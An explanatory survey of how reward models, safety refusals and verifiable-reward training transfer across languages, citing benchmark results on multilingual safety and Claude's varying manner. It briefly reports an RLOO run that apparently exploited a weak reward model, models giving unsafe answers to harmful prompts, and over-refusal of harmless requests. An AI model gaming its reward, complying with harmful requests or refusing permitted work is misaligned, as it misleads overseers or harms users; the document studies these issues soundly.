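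Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished chat model. It wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and the answers with the highest and lowest rewards for each prompt became a preference pair for DPO. GPT-4o judged the tuned models' answers to 805 other prompts against GPT-4 Turbo's. Tuning with the English reward model raised the win rate most in Spanish, by 9.3 points. The English reward model produced better results than the one trained on the target language in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and tied with it in Chinese.

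All the non-English preference pairs were machine translations, so the experiment doesn't show how English pairs would compare with pairs that Korean speakers wrote and judged. It supports the narrower conclusion that a developer who has only English pairs may gain little by translating them to train a reward model. The four languages also all have plenty of text online, so the results don't show what would happen in a language with less, such as Swahili.

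### Why translated pairs might do worse

Hong and colleagues think English training does the least damage to what the starting model has learned. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how far its internal representations of the five versions had collapsed into a single pattern. The English reward models stayed closest to the starting model, while the Korean ones collapsed the most. Llama 3.2 collapsed more than Qwen2.5, and its non-English reward models were also less accurate.

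This is a correlation, and poor translations might have caused both the collapse and the lower accuracy. English was the only language with untranslated training text.

*Reuse Your Rewards* avoids part of this problem by using human ratings made in each language. Researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT trained reward models on ratings of summaries in six languages and chat answers in three. They then used each reward model to improve a model in another language, either through reinforcement learning or by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Human judges preferred the results to the SFT model's answers in up to about 70% of comparisons. A reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one trained on ratings in the target language.

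The researchers suggest that a reward model picks up accidental preferences for particular words. A Spanish language model can raise its score by using the words a Spanish reward model favours, but it rarely writes the words a German reward model favours. Their direct evidence is weak, because word counts alone explained almost as much of the variation in a reward model's scores in other languages (63%) as in its own (65%).

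One of Hong and colleagues' results fits this explanation better. The Llama reward model trained on Chinese translations got 86.6% of the English reasoning questions right but only 52.6% of the Chinese ones. It had evidently learned to recognise good reasoning, so something in the Chinese text probably lowered its accuracy.

*Reuse Your Rewards* also compared using a reward model directly in a new language with training a new one on a translation of the same data. For summaries, choosing the answer with the highest reward gave an average win-rate of 58.8% with the original reward models and 57.5% with those trained on translated data. The difference is small, but using the original model also takes less work.

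### How much accuracy falls outside English

A reward model trained on English can judge Chinese answers better than one trained on Chinese, but still be much worse at judging Chinese answers than English ones. Hong and colleagues' Llama reward model, trained on English, scored 90.0% on the English test, 79.3% on the Spanish and 70.2% on the Chinese.

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) measured this drop more widely, translating RewardBench into 23 languages and testing 25 models. These were conventional reward models, DPO-tuned models whose probabilities imply a reward, and general language models told to pick the better answer. Accuracy was on average 3% lower than in English for the general language models, and more than 8% lower for each of the other two groups. The largest drops were 6% for the general models and more than 13% for the others.

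GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language, while the accuracy of a conventional reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 79.8% in Spanish to 64.0% in Hebrew. The reward model's accuracy fell from its English level by 20.8 points on ordinary chat and 6.6 points on reasoning. The drop on chat resembles the weakness in Chinese chat that Hong and colleagues found, and it matters because preference tuning is mostly meant to improve chat.

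Bad translations account for some of the drop. Using Google Translate instead of a weaker system raised accuracy by one to three points. But after corrections, annotators in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with at least 94% of the benchmark's choices, so translation had rarely changed which answer was better.

Newer starting models seem to have reduced the problem. For *CroCo*, Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained on English preferences but built on the multilingual Qwen3 8B. It scored 88.2% across the 23 languages.

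Higher accuracy on such tests doesn't reliably mean better tuning, though. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, the ranking of reward models by accuracy had a correlation of only 0.1 with their ranking by tuning results. Similarly, Hong and colleagues' reward models tied in Chinese, even though the English one had been close to guessing on Chinese chat.

### The same answer can get a different score

Accuracy on pairs only measures how often the better answer scores higher than the worse one. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck et al., 2026) compared the scores themselves, using four reward models and four general language models on the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic versions tended to score highest, and English, Italian and French versions lowest. For the reward models, languages with a smaller share of web text tended to have higher average scores (correlation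 −0.81).

For a prompt about why free speech leads to hate speech, a reward model correctly scored an answer that challenged the premise higher than one that accepted it, in both English and Ukrainian. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A developer who filtered answers in both languages with a single cut-off between those scores would have rejected the English version and kept the Ukrainian one.

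A constant shift like this cancels out when tuning compares only answers in the same language. If the answers differ in language, a model might earn a higher reward just by switching to Hindi. Zhou and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. They translated prompts and answers together, so their results don't show how a reward model would score a Hindi answer to an English prompt.

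Correcting each language's scores by a fixed amount closed an average of 60.9% of the gap in acceptance rates between languages. The rest remained partly because language affected some answers' scores more than others.

### When tuning exploits a weak reward model

The multilingual reward model that Dang and colleagues used looked almost equally reliable in every language they list. It agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 87.3% of the time on average, with 87.9% agreement in English and 84.4% in Turkish. In this test, it compared answers from two existing models. Online tuning is a harder test, because the language model may produce new answers that the reward model overrates.

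The model trained with RLOO on the large 23-language mixture got significantly worse after half a pass through the data, while every other run gave its best results at the end of two full passes. Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to exploit the reward model in languages where the reward model was weaker. DPO on the same mixture did not deteriorate, which fits this explanation because DPO is an offline method.

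The length of the run could also explain the decline. Half a pass through the large run's 230,000 prompts covers 115,000, more than the 100,000 each smaller run covered in two passes. The smaller runs might have declined too if they had continued. The win-rates Dang and colleagues report for the large run come from its best point, so they don't reflect the later decline.

### Reward models trained on many languages

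*mR3* trains reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, and the models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The earlier R3 models work similarly but were trained only on English data. The table shows the accuracy (%) of Qwen3 14B and of the mR3 and R3 models built on it.

| Test | Qwen3 14B | R3, English data | mR3, 72 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (English) | 89.7 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
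| M-RewardBench (23 languages) | 88.5 | 88.1 | 89.2 |
| MM-Eval (18 languages) | 84.3 | 84.0 | 86.1 |
| IndoPref (Indonesian) | 73.2 | 72.7 | 74.1 |

English training raised accuracy in English and slightly lowered it on the other tests, while multilingual training raised it on all four. The multilingual advantage over R3 is only one to two points outside English, and some of it may come from the amount of data, because this version of R3 was trained on just 4,000 examples.

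Training a reward model on more languages doesn't guarantee that it will improve in each one. NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter reward model trained on English data scored 88.3% on M-RewardBench, and its multilingual counterpart of the same size scored 89.0%. On the Indonesian test, the English-trained model scored higher, 69.6% to 68.4%.

Reward models trained on preference data in different languages can also differ in how much they favor long answers. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English parts of their dataset and another on the multilingual part, then tested both in English. When the right and wrong answers were both short, each model picked the right one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3%. The annotators came from different companies and the prompts also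 differed, so language may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a reward model that overrates long answers in English could well do the same in Korean.

### Low-resource languages

*Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that none of M-RewardBench's 23 languages is low-resource. The paper's own test, for models that judge answers about images, adds Bengali and Kazakh. *Relic* (2025) notes that nearly all public reward models were trained on preferences in high-resource languages, and warns that they may give inaccurate rewards in low-resource Indian languages. It proposes putting a few examples in the reward model's prompt instead of collecting enough preference data to train a new one.

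*mR3* offers some encouraging evidence. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the reward model's written reasoning, including in some low-resource languages absent from its training data. On a scale from 1 to 3, its logic averaged 2.67, compared with 2.05 for Qwen3. Its explanations were better, but a reward model can produce a good explanation and still pick the wrong answer.

Some qualities of a good answer have no close English equivalent. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Japanese and Korean honorifics, which depend on the relationship between the speakers. An English preference pair can teach a reward model that politeness matters, but not which Korean verb ending is polite enough for a customer or too formal for a friend. Translated benchmarks are also unlikely to test this, because their better and worse answers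 were written in English and differ in other ways.

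## Do refusals and opinions learned in English hold in other languages?

Refusals learned in English often carry over to other languages, but less reliably to those the model handles poorly. In one experiment, preference tuning on English refusals cut the share of harmful requests that a 70-billion-parameter model answered unsafely from 68.7% to 9.1%, averaged over six languages including Slovenian and Latvian. Tuning in all 12 of the experiment's languages cut it to 0.8%. Researchers know less about whether opinions carry over. Tuning moved several models' answers to survey questions closer to Americans' answers, but the questions were in English. Anthropic has found that Claude's manner varies with the user's language, and doesn't yet know why.

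### Safety training on Llama 2 in ten languages

A model that fails to refuse a harmful request may comply, or it may misunderstand the request and write something irrelevant. To separate these failures, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, translated the answers into English and used GPT-4 to sort them into refusals, harmful answers and off-topic ones. The harmful rate is the share of on-topic answers that were harmful. GPT-4's own harmful rate was at most 2% in nine high-resource languages and between 25% and 38% in nine low-resource ones.

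To test whether training could close such a gap, the researchers translated an English safety dataset into nine other languages and used it for SFT on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. They then trained a multilingual reward model and applied PPO. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. The table also includes Meta's own Llama 2 Chat.

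| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource (%) | Harmful rate, low-resource (%) | On topic, high-resource (%) | On topic, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| After multilingual SFT | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| After multilingual SFT and PPO | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Multilingual SFT lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages but only 9.8 points in the low-resource ones, even though both groups had translated examples. PPO, which started from the SFT model, raised the harmful rate in both groups, so preference tuning seems to have undone part of the gain. Neither stage did much to keep answers on topic, which Shen and colleagues attribute to training data that covered only safety and ethics.

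Multiplying Llama 2 Chat's average rates suggests that it refused about 58% of the harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 16% in low-resource ones, up from 7% and 5% for the base model. Meta's mostly English tuning therefore carried over, but weakly. The share of all prompts that got a harmful answer was lower in the low-resource languages, at about 21% compared with 32%, because most answers there were off topic. A low count of harmful answers in a language such as Igbo can therefore simply mean that the model is bad at that language.

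The researchers also tried SFT in one language at a time. Training in a high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, and training in a low-resource language helped in neither group. They plausibly blame pre-training, because Llama 2 had seen so little text in the low-resource languages, but translation may also be a cause. The same small translation model produced the training data, the test prompts and the English versions of the answers, so its mistakes in Kamba could have weakened the training and made sensible answers look off topic. The experiment shows that machine-translated safety data did little for a model this weak in the language, though good Kamba data might do more.

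### English refusals in 11 other European languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested English-only preference tuning. They started from public versions of the Llama 3.1 chat models that other developers had altered to stop them refusing. They then applied DPO, using pairs with a refusal as the chosen answer and a harmful response as the rejected one. Each language had 2,889 pairs for training and 1,400 harmful prompts for testing.

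The table shows the percentage of test prompts that got an unsafe answer. The high-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, but these six languages all have far more text online than Igbo.

| Languages of the preference pairs | 8B model, high-resource | 8B model, lower-resource | 70B model, high-resource | 70B model, lower-resource |
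|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| The six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

Tuning on English preference pairs alone removed most of the unsafe answers in every language, but the larger model still gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of Slovenian prompts and 13.5% of Slovak ones. Adding pairs in all 12 languages brought both rates below 1.5%. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only tuning is not enough.

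The smaller model's results support that conclusion less strongly. In the lower-resource languages, it did better with English pairs alone than with all 12 languages. The researchers also tuned it on each language separately, and Latvian pairs left 8.1% of Latvian prompts with unsafe answers, compared with 6.2% for English pairs. The evidence for adding other languages therefore comes mainly from the larger model, for which the 12-language mixture also had 12 times as many pairs as the English one.

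The starting models may make English tuning look more effective than it is. Meta had already trained them to refuse, and the later alteration suppressed this behaviour. English pairs may have restored refusals across languages rather than taught them from scratch. A base model like the one Shen and colleagues used has no such behaviour to restore.

A model can also refuse safely but in the wrong language. After English-only tuning, the share of answers that the 8-billion-parameter model gave in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70-billion-parameter model almost always answered in the user's language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest of the finished models in the study and answered no more than 2% of prompts unsafely, but it nearly always refused with the same English sentence. Such a refusal protects other people from misuse, but someone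 who asks about self-harm in Latvian may not understand it.

Because every chosen answer was a refusal, tuning could also have made the models refuse harmless requests too often. The researchers checked the fluency and correctness of answers to harmless prompts, which would not necessarily reveal this. The tuned models mostly scored within 0.6 points of their starting versions on translated MMLU questions, but a model can answer exam questions correctly and still refuse reasonable requests. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), which proposes another way to carry refusals across languages, reports that models refused harmless requests about as rarely with its method as before.

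### The reward gap between languages

A model's probabilities can show how strongly it favours a refusal. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, define the reward gap as

gap = log p(safe answer) / length of safe answer − log p(unsafe answer) / length of unsafe answer

where length is the number of tokens. Dividing by length matters because refusals tend to be short, and a long answer has a lower total probability simply because it has more tokens. No separate reward model is involved.

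For the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1, the average gap was 1.58 in English. This means that a typical token in the safe answer was about e^1.58, or 4.9, times as likely as a typical token in the unsafe one. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, so the ratio was only 1.05. The researchers measured the gap on 100 safety questions and also counted how often each model answered them unsafely:

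| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, gap | Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe (%) | Gemma 2 9B, gap | Gemma 2 9B, unsafe (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, gap | Qwen2.5 7B, unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9 | 2.32 | 0 | 1.87 | 13 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22 | 0.69 | 9 | 1.81 | 9 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15 | 0.76 | 4 | 0.78 | 20 |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50 | 0.44 | 14 | 0.69 | 21 |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55 | 0.42 | 24 | 0.14 | 69 |
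| Swahili | 0.05 | 57 | 0.41 | 26 | 0.20 | 98 |

Languages with a larger gap generally had fewer unsafe answers. Zhao and colleagues attribute the large English gap to the amount of safety tuning developers do in a model's main language. Qwen2.5 fits this explanation, because it is built for both English and Chinese and its gap is nearly the same in both. However, a model's main languages also have the most pre-training text, so these figures can't separate the effect of safety tuning from that of pre-training. Machine translation may also contribute, because the question and both answers were translated from English, and any model would assign a low probability to an awkward Swahili refusal.

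Their method, Multilingual Reward Gap Optimization (MPO), uses the English gap as a target for the other languages. For each translated pair, the loss is

loss = (β × gap in the other language − English gap in the starting model)²

With β = 1 and Llama's average gaps, the Swahili loss starts at (0.05 − 1.58)² = 2.34. It falls to 0.34 when the Swahili gap reaches 1 and to zero at 1.58, then rises again if the gap keeps growing. By contrast, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, even when the pair is a bad translation. MPO also adds a second term that keeps the model's internal representations of English prompts close to their original values.

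The researchers trained Llama 3.1 with MPO and with DPO on the same 700 pairs, made up of 100 English pairs and their translations into six languages. They then tested the models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. The table shows the percentage of prompts that did not get a proper refusal, so off-topic answers count as failures.

| Language | Before tuning | After DPO | After MPO |
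|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Korean | 52.4 | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| Arabic | 16.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 22.9 | 12.4 |
| Swahili | 37.8 | 37.1 | 10.8 |

DPO worked well in Chinese and Arabic but hardly changed the failure rate in Swahili, even though the training data included 100 Swahili pairs. MPO cut Swahili failures by more than two thirds, so the model could learn to refuse in Swahili from a small amount of translated data, but how well it learned depended heavily on the training method. Gemma 2 was safer to begin with, and MPO lowered its average failure rate from 11.0% to 6.8%, while DPO lowered it only to 10.6%.

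Other abilities stayed about the same. Llama's average over the six non-English languages fell from 45.4% to 44.7% on translated MMLU and rose from 40.1% to 44.7% on the arithmetic test MGSM. Removing the term that protects English lowered Llama's average failure rate on MultiJail further, from 6.0% to 4.9%, but also lowered the average score on translated MT-Bench conversations from 5.25 to 4.86. Replacing the term with a KL penalty raised the failure rate to 42.1%, higher than before any tuning.

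MPO still needs training pairs in every language it is meant to improve. Leaving languages out of training seems to make models less safe even with newer methods. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, a variant trained only on high-resource languages did consistently worse than the full method, and Qwen3-8B still gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of MultiJail prompts.

### Some newer models are less safe in English

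Some commercial chat models no longer follow the pattern that Shen and colleagues found in GPT-4. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the MultiJail prompts to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. They tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings, and collected ten answers per prompt from each. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers, and its safe-or-unsafe verdicts matched those of two human graders at least 93% of the time on a sample of 300.

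Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. GPT models more often followed the usual pattern, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese.

The 22 configurations are not independent, because the researchers ran each model at up to four settings. The Grok and DeepSeek results probably come from about five models. The pattern also appeared on a second benchmark, where 22 of 53 configurations were weakest in English, including eight GPT ones that had not been on the first.

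Zhang and colleagues also checked whether Grok looked safer in Bengali or Swahili only because it hadn't understood the request. A language model classified only 2.2% of Grok's answers as comprehension failures, and after correction for these, English was still 6 to 9 points worse than every low-resource language. By contrast, most of Llama 2 Chat's answers in low-resource languages were off topic.

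To separate the model's weaknesses from those of the test, the researchers borrowed a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's robustness and each prompt's difficulty together:

P(safe answer) = σ( a × [ (robustness + adjustment for the language) − (prompt difficulty + language difficulty + extra difficulty of this prompt in this language) ] )

Here *a* measures how sharply a prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones. If *a* is 1 and robustness exceeds difficulty by 2, the chance of a safe answer is 88%. The last term accounts for a prompt being unusually hard to refuse in a particular language, such as Javanese, beyond how models do in that language generally. This extra difficulty affected 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

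Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in this extra difficulty, though it explained some extreme cases, such as a prompt in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution, in 12 of them.

The benchmark also counts a refusal as safe even when the question is harmless. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from misusing one's credit card. A model could therefore score well in Bengali partly by refusing questions it should answer.

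The cause of the English weakness is unknown, though the researchers suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently. The study compares only finished commercial models, so it can't show how much of their refusal behaviour came from English data. Even the most recent models tested, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are older than today's best. The study does show that weaker refusals in low-resource languages are not inevitable.

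### Whose opinions do tuned models express?

A model should refuse to help with a robbery in any language, but people in different countries disagree on many questions. To see which countries models agree with, Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions that pollsters asked in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. A model's agreement with a country is 100% when the probability it gives each answer equals the share of the country's respondents who chose it.

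The Llama 2 base model agreed with Americans 0.3 points more than with Jordanians, and for Llama 2 Chat this lead was 4.5 points. The American lead over China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base model agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, but the chat model agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. The American lead over Germany and Australia did not change significantly. Tülu, Starling and Zephyr showed similar trends, although their preference judgements came from GPT-4 rather than American annotators.

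These shifts are small and relative. The American lead over Jordan can grow because a model moves towards American answers, away from Jordanian ones, or both. The questions were also in English, so the models might answer differently in Arabic.

Tuning also widened gaps between dialects of English. Ryan and colleagues used transcripts of a guessing game in which one player describes a secret word without using certain related words. The models had to name the word from a conversation between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers. Before tuning, they got about 5% to 8% right, with little difference between the groups. SFT on UltraChat raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Across the models, the largest gap between dialects after tuning was 17.1 points.

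Tuning improved the model's understanding of every group in that comparison, but it helped Indian speakers about half as much. Preference tuning changed the results far less than SFT did, although it gave Zephyr a further significant gain in American English. Tuning also benefits some languages more than others, but translation and a shortage of English tuning data can't explain the gap between these groups of English speakers.

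### A reward model's views that did not spread

A reward model can have preferences that never reach the model it trains. Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling's reward model score each of 181 countries as the answer. It ranked the United States above 99.4% of the others. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking correlated at 0.93 with American adults' opinions. Morocco was also among its highest-ranked countries, so the pattern isn't purely Western.

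The Starling chat model was trained with PPO on this reward model's scores but did not end up with the same ranking of countries. Starling's ranking, based on the probability it assigned to each answer, correlated weakly with the reward model's and strongly with those of other models built on Mistral. The researchers think the training prompts rarely raised such questions, so the reward model's ranking had little chance to affect training.

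This fits the formula for online preference tuning, which averages the reward over the training prompts only. Yet English refusals spread to languages with no training prompts, as did the reduction in toxic text after English DPO. One difference is that a harmful request in Slovenian closely resembles English requests in the training data, apart from its language, while a question about flags has no counterpart in that data. A behaviour may therefore carry over more easily to a new language than to a new subject, though nobody has compared the two directly.

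### How Claude's manner varies by language

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) compares answers across languages in 309,815 real conversations about subjective tasks, such as asking for advice. The sample drew equally on 20 languages and three models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Tran's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (2026) reports that the conversations took place over two weeks in May.

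The researchers used Claude to label which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in Claude's answers in each conversation. They then reduced these values to four scales, based on which ones tended to appear together. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so that a difference between Hindi and Russian would not simply reflect what people asked about. The table shows the languages in which Claude's answers leaned most strongly towards each end of the scales.

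| Scale | Strongest lean to the first end | Strongest lean to the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi and Arabic | English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Execution here means giving a polished, confident result instead of dwelling on uncertainty. The languages differed most on warmth and rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more likely to joke, use polite phrases and praise the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different impressions of how good it is.

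The four scales capture only about 15% of the variation in Claude's behaviour that remains after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Claude also did the labelling, which adds some uncertainty because a model trained mostly on English might label ordinary politeness in Arabic as special warmth. Users who write in Hindi may also differ from those who write in Russian in ways the controls miss.

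Anthropic offers several possible causes. Training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data. The kinds of text available also differ between languages, and professional writing may be overrepresented in some. Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms. If the first explanation is right, the training transfers incompletely, and the caution and rigour that Anthropic trained into Claude come through most fully in English. Following conversational norms would be a sensible adjustment, at least where it affects tone and not the substance of the advice.

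The study's results don't show which of these explanations is right because it covers only finished models. Measuring one model on the same prompts in each language, before and after preference tuning, would show whether tuning creates the differences or they were already there. Anthropic could do this with Claude, but outside researchers can't because the company doesn't release the intermediate versions.

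## Does reinforcement learning on checkable answers show the same pattern?

The pattern is partly the same. Training a model on English problems whose answers a program can check usually improves it in other languages too, though low-resource languages gain less from this than from problems in their own language. But in the largest experiment, the worst losses came from leaving English out of the training. This kind of training can also make a model reason in English even when every training problem is in Ukrainian, because its English reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

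### A program instead of a judge

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program rather than a judge scores the model's final answer by comparing it with a known solution. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

When answers can be checked, the reward can't reflect the tastes of English-speaking annotators. It also can't be less reliable in Swahili, as a reward model can, because 42 is as correct in Swahili as in English. If training in English still improves performance less in Swahili than in English, the cause must lie in the model or the problems. The comparison also matters because this kind of training is now a large part of post-training, and researchers have studied it mostly in English.

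The experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and closely resembles RLOO:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, for example eight.
2. The program gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation.
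4. Training makes the answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The problems therefore have to suit the model's ability, which may differ between languages.

GRPO doesn't require a checkable answer. *DeepSeekMath* paired it with a reward model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that GRPO brought the model closer to human preferences. Lambert notes that the standard version puts a KL penalty in the loss, though some developers leave it out.

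### English training helped every language, but Swahili least

In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families, each with up to 8 billion parameters. Three were base models, and the other six had already had some post-training. They trained each model separately in each of 11 languages, and once more on a mixture of all 11. A program generated the training problems, which were puzzles in arithmetic, logic, games and similar areas, and made them harder as the model improved. Each run used 32,000 prompts, and the model generated eight answers to each.

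A correct answer earned 1 point, plus half a point for the right format and half a point for reasoning in the target language, which was always English in one set of runs and the prompt's language in the other. Wrong answers earned nothing, so a model couldn't score points just by reasoning in the target language.

The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the kinds used in training. These runs rewarded reasoning in English.

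| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the test language | Trained on all 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 25.9 | 23.8 |
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 | 23.2 |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 | 23.1 |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 24.0 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 22.6 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 20.7 |

English training helped in every language, including Italian and Korean, which no run used for training. It gave French 85% of the gain from training on French, but gave Swahili only 54% of the gain from training on Swahili. No other single language was much better for Swahili. The best, apart from Swahili itself, was Telugu, with 20.5 points.

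The models trained on Swahili prompts mostly reasoned in English, because the reward encouraged it. The extra gain from Swahili prompts therefore can't come mainly from learning to reason in Swahili. More likely, the models got better at understanding the puzzles' Swahili instructions. The advantage nearly disappeared on kinds of puzzles that were not in the training, where Swahili accuracy rose by 7.4 points after Swahili training and 5.9 points after English training.

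### Large losses when English was missing

The same experiment produced severe losses, mainly in the three Qwen3 models that Alibaba had already post-trained. One set of tests had tasks such as sorting words or spelling them backwards, and the words were in English even when the instructions were not. After training on Swahili alone, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 19.2 points lower on these tasks with English instructions but 6.6 points higher with Swahili ones. After training on Telugu, it scored 13.6 points lower with English instructions and 7.6 points higher with Telugu ones. A developer who tested only in the training language would have missed both losses.

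Accuracy fell more widely on difficult mathematics. The next table shows the change in accuracy on the three harder levels of PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, averaged over 18 languages. These runs also rewarded reasoning in English.

| Language of training prompts | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.4 | −4.2 | −3.9 |
| Spanish | −7.2 | −19.2 | −8.6 |
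| German | −13.4 | −22.6 | −12.7 |
| Swahili | −16.2 | −25.5 | −25.7 |
| Telugu | −23.0 | −18.5 | −28.5 |
| All 11 languages | −12.8 | −22.4 | −8.9 |

English-only training was the safest for all three models, though even it lowered scores by a few points. Including English as one of 11 training languages gave the 4-billion-parameter model almost no protection. Reasoning in English was not enough either, since the reward encouraged it in all of these runs. The benefit came from the English prompts, for reasons that are still unclear.

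The base versions of the same models improved on hard mathematics. In tests outside the training language, averaged over the single-language runs, the 4-billion-parameter base model's score rose by 14.0 points to 17.4%, while the post-trained version's fell by 20.7 points to 18.1%. The two finished almost level, which suggests that training on puzzles erased much of the mathematical skill that Alibaba's post-training had added, although scores on easy problems hardly fell.

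Dobler and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the order of Spanish and German in the table may be chance. Losses of 20 points that recur across runs are much less likely to be. They also used one training recipe for every model and no KL penalty. They think a penalty might have reduced the losses, but also the gains. When the training prompts were only in Swahili, though, a penalty would not have directly limited changes in the answers to English prompts.

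### Why German training beat English training in another experiment

*Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base with GRPO on translated mathematics problems and tested it on the arithmetic benchmark MGSM in ten languages. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training language | Average of ten languages | English | Bengali | Swahili |
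|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.8 | 63.4 | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| English | 62.7 | 85.8 | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| Chinese | 66.0 | 86.1 | 48.3 | 10.3 |
| German | 71.5 | 91.0 | 63.3 | 15.9 |

Reinforcement learning in English carried over very well to Bengali, and reinforcement learning in German carried over even better. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same kind of data, the training language hardly mattered: models trained in English, Chinese and German all averaged between 45.2% and 46.9%. A second base model, SmolLM3-3B-Base, also did better after reinforcement learning in German (69.9%) than in English (64.6%).

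In the researchers' own results, French and Japanese training produced averages of 70.7% and 70.9%, close to the German figure. This fits poorly with their suggestion that German grammar and its distance from other languages may have encouraged more general reasoning.

The language of the reasoning is a better explanation. On German problems from a harder test, MMath500, none of the German-trained model's solutions counted as German. In the printed example, it worked in English with a few German nouns. The English-trained model still wrote 96.2% of its solutions to the German problems in German, counting both right and wrong ones. It had been trained only on English problems, so nothing in its training had rewarded switching to English for a German one. German training did reward the switch, because the program checked only the final answer.

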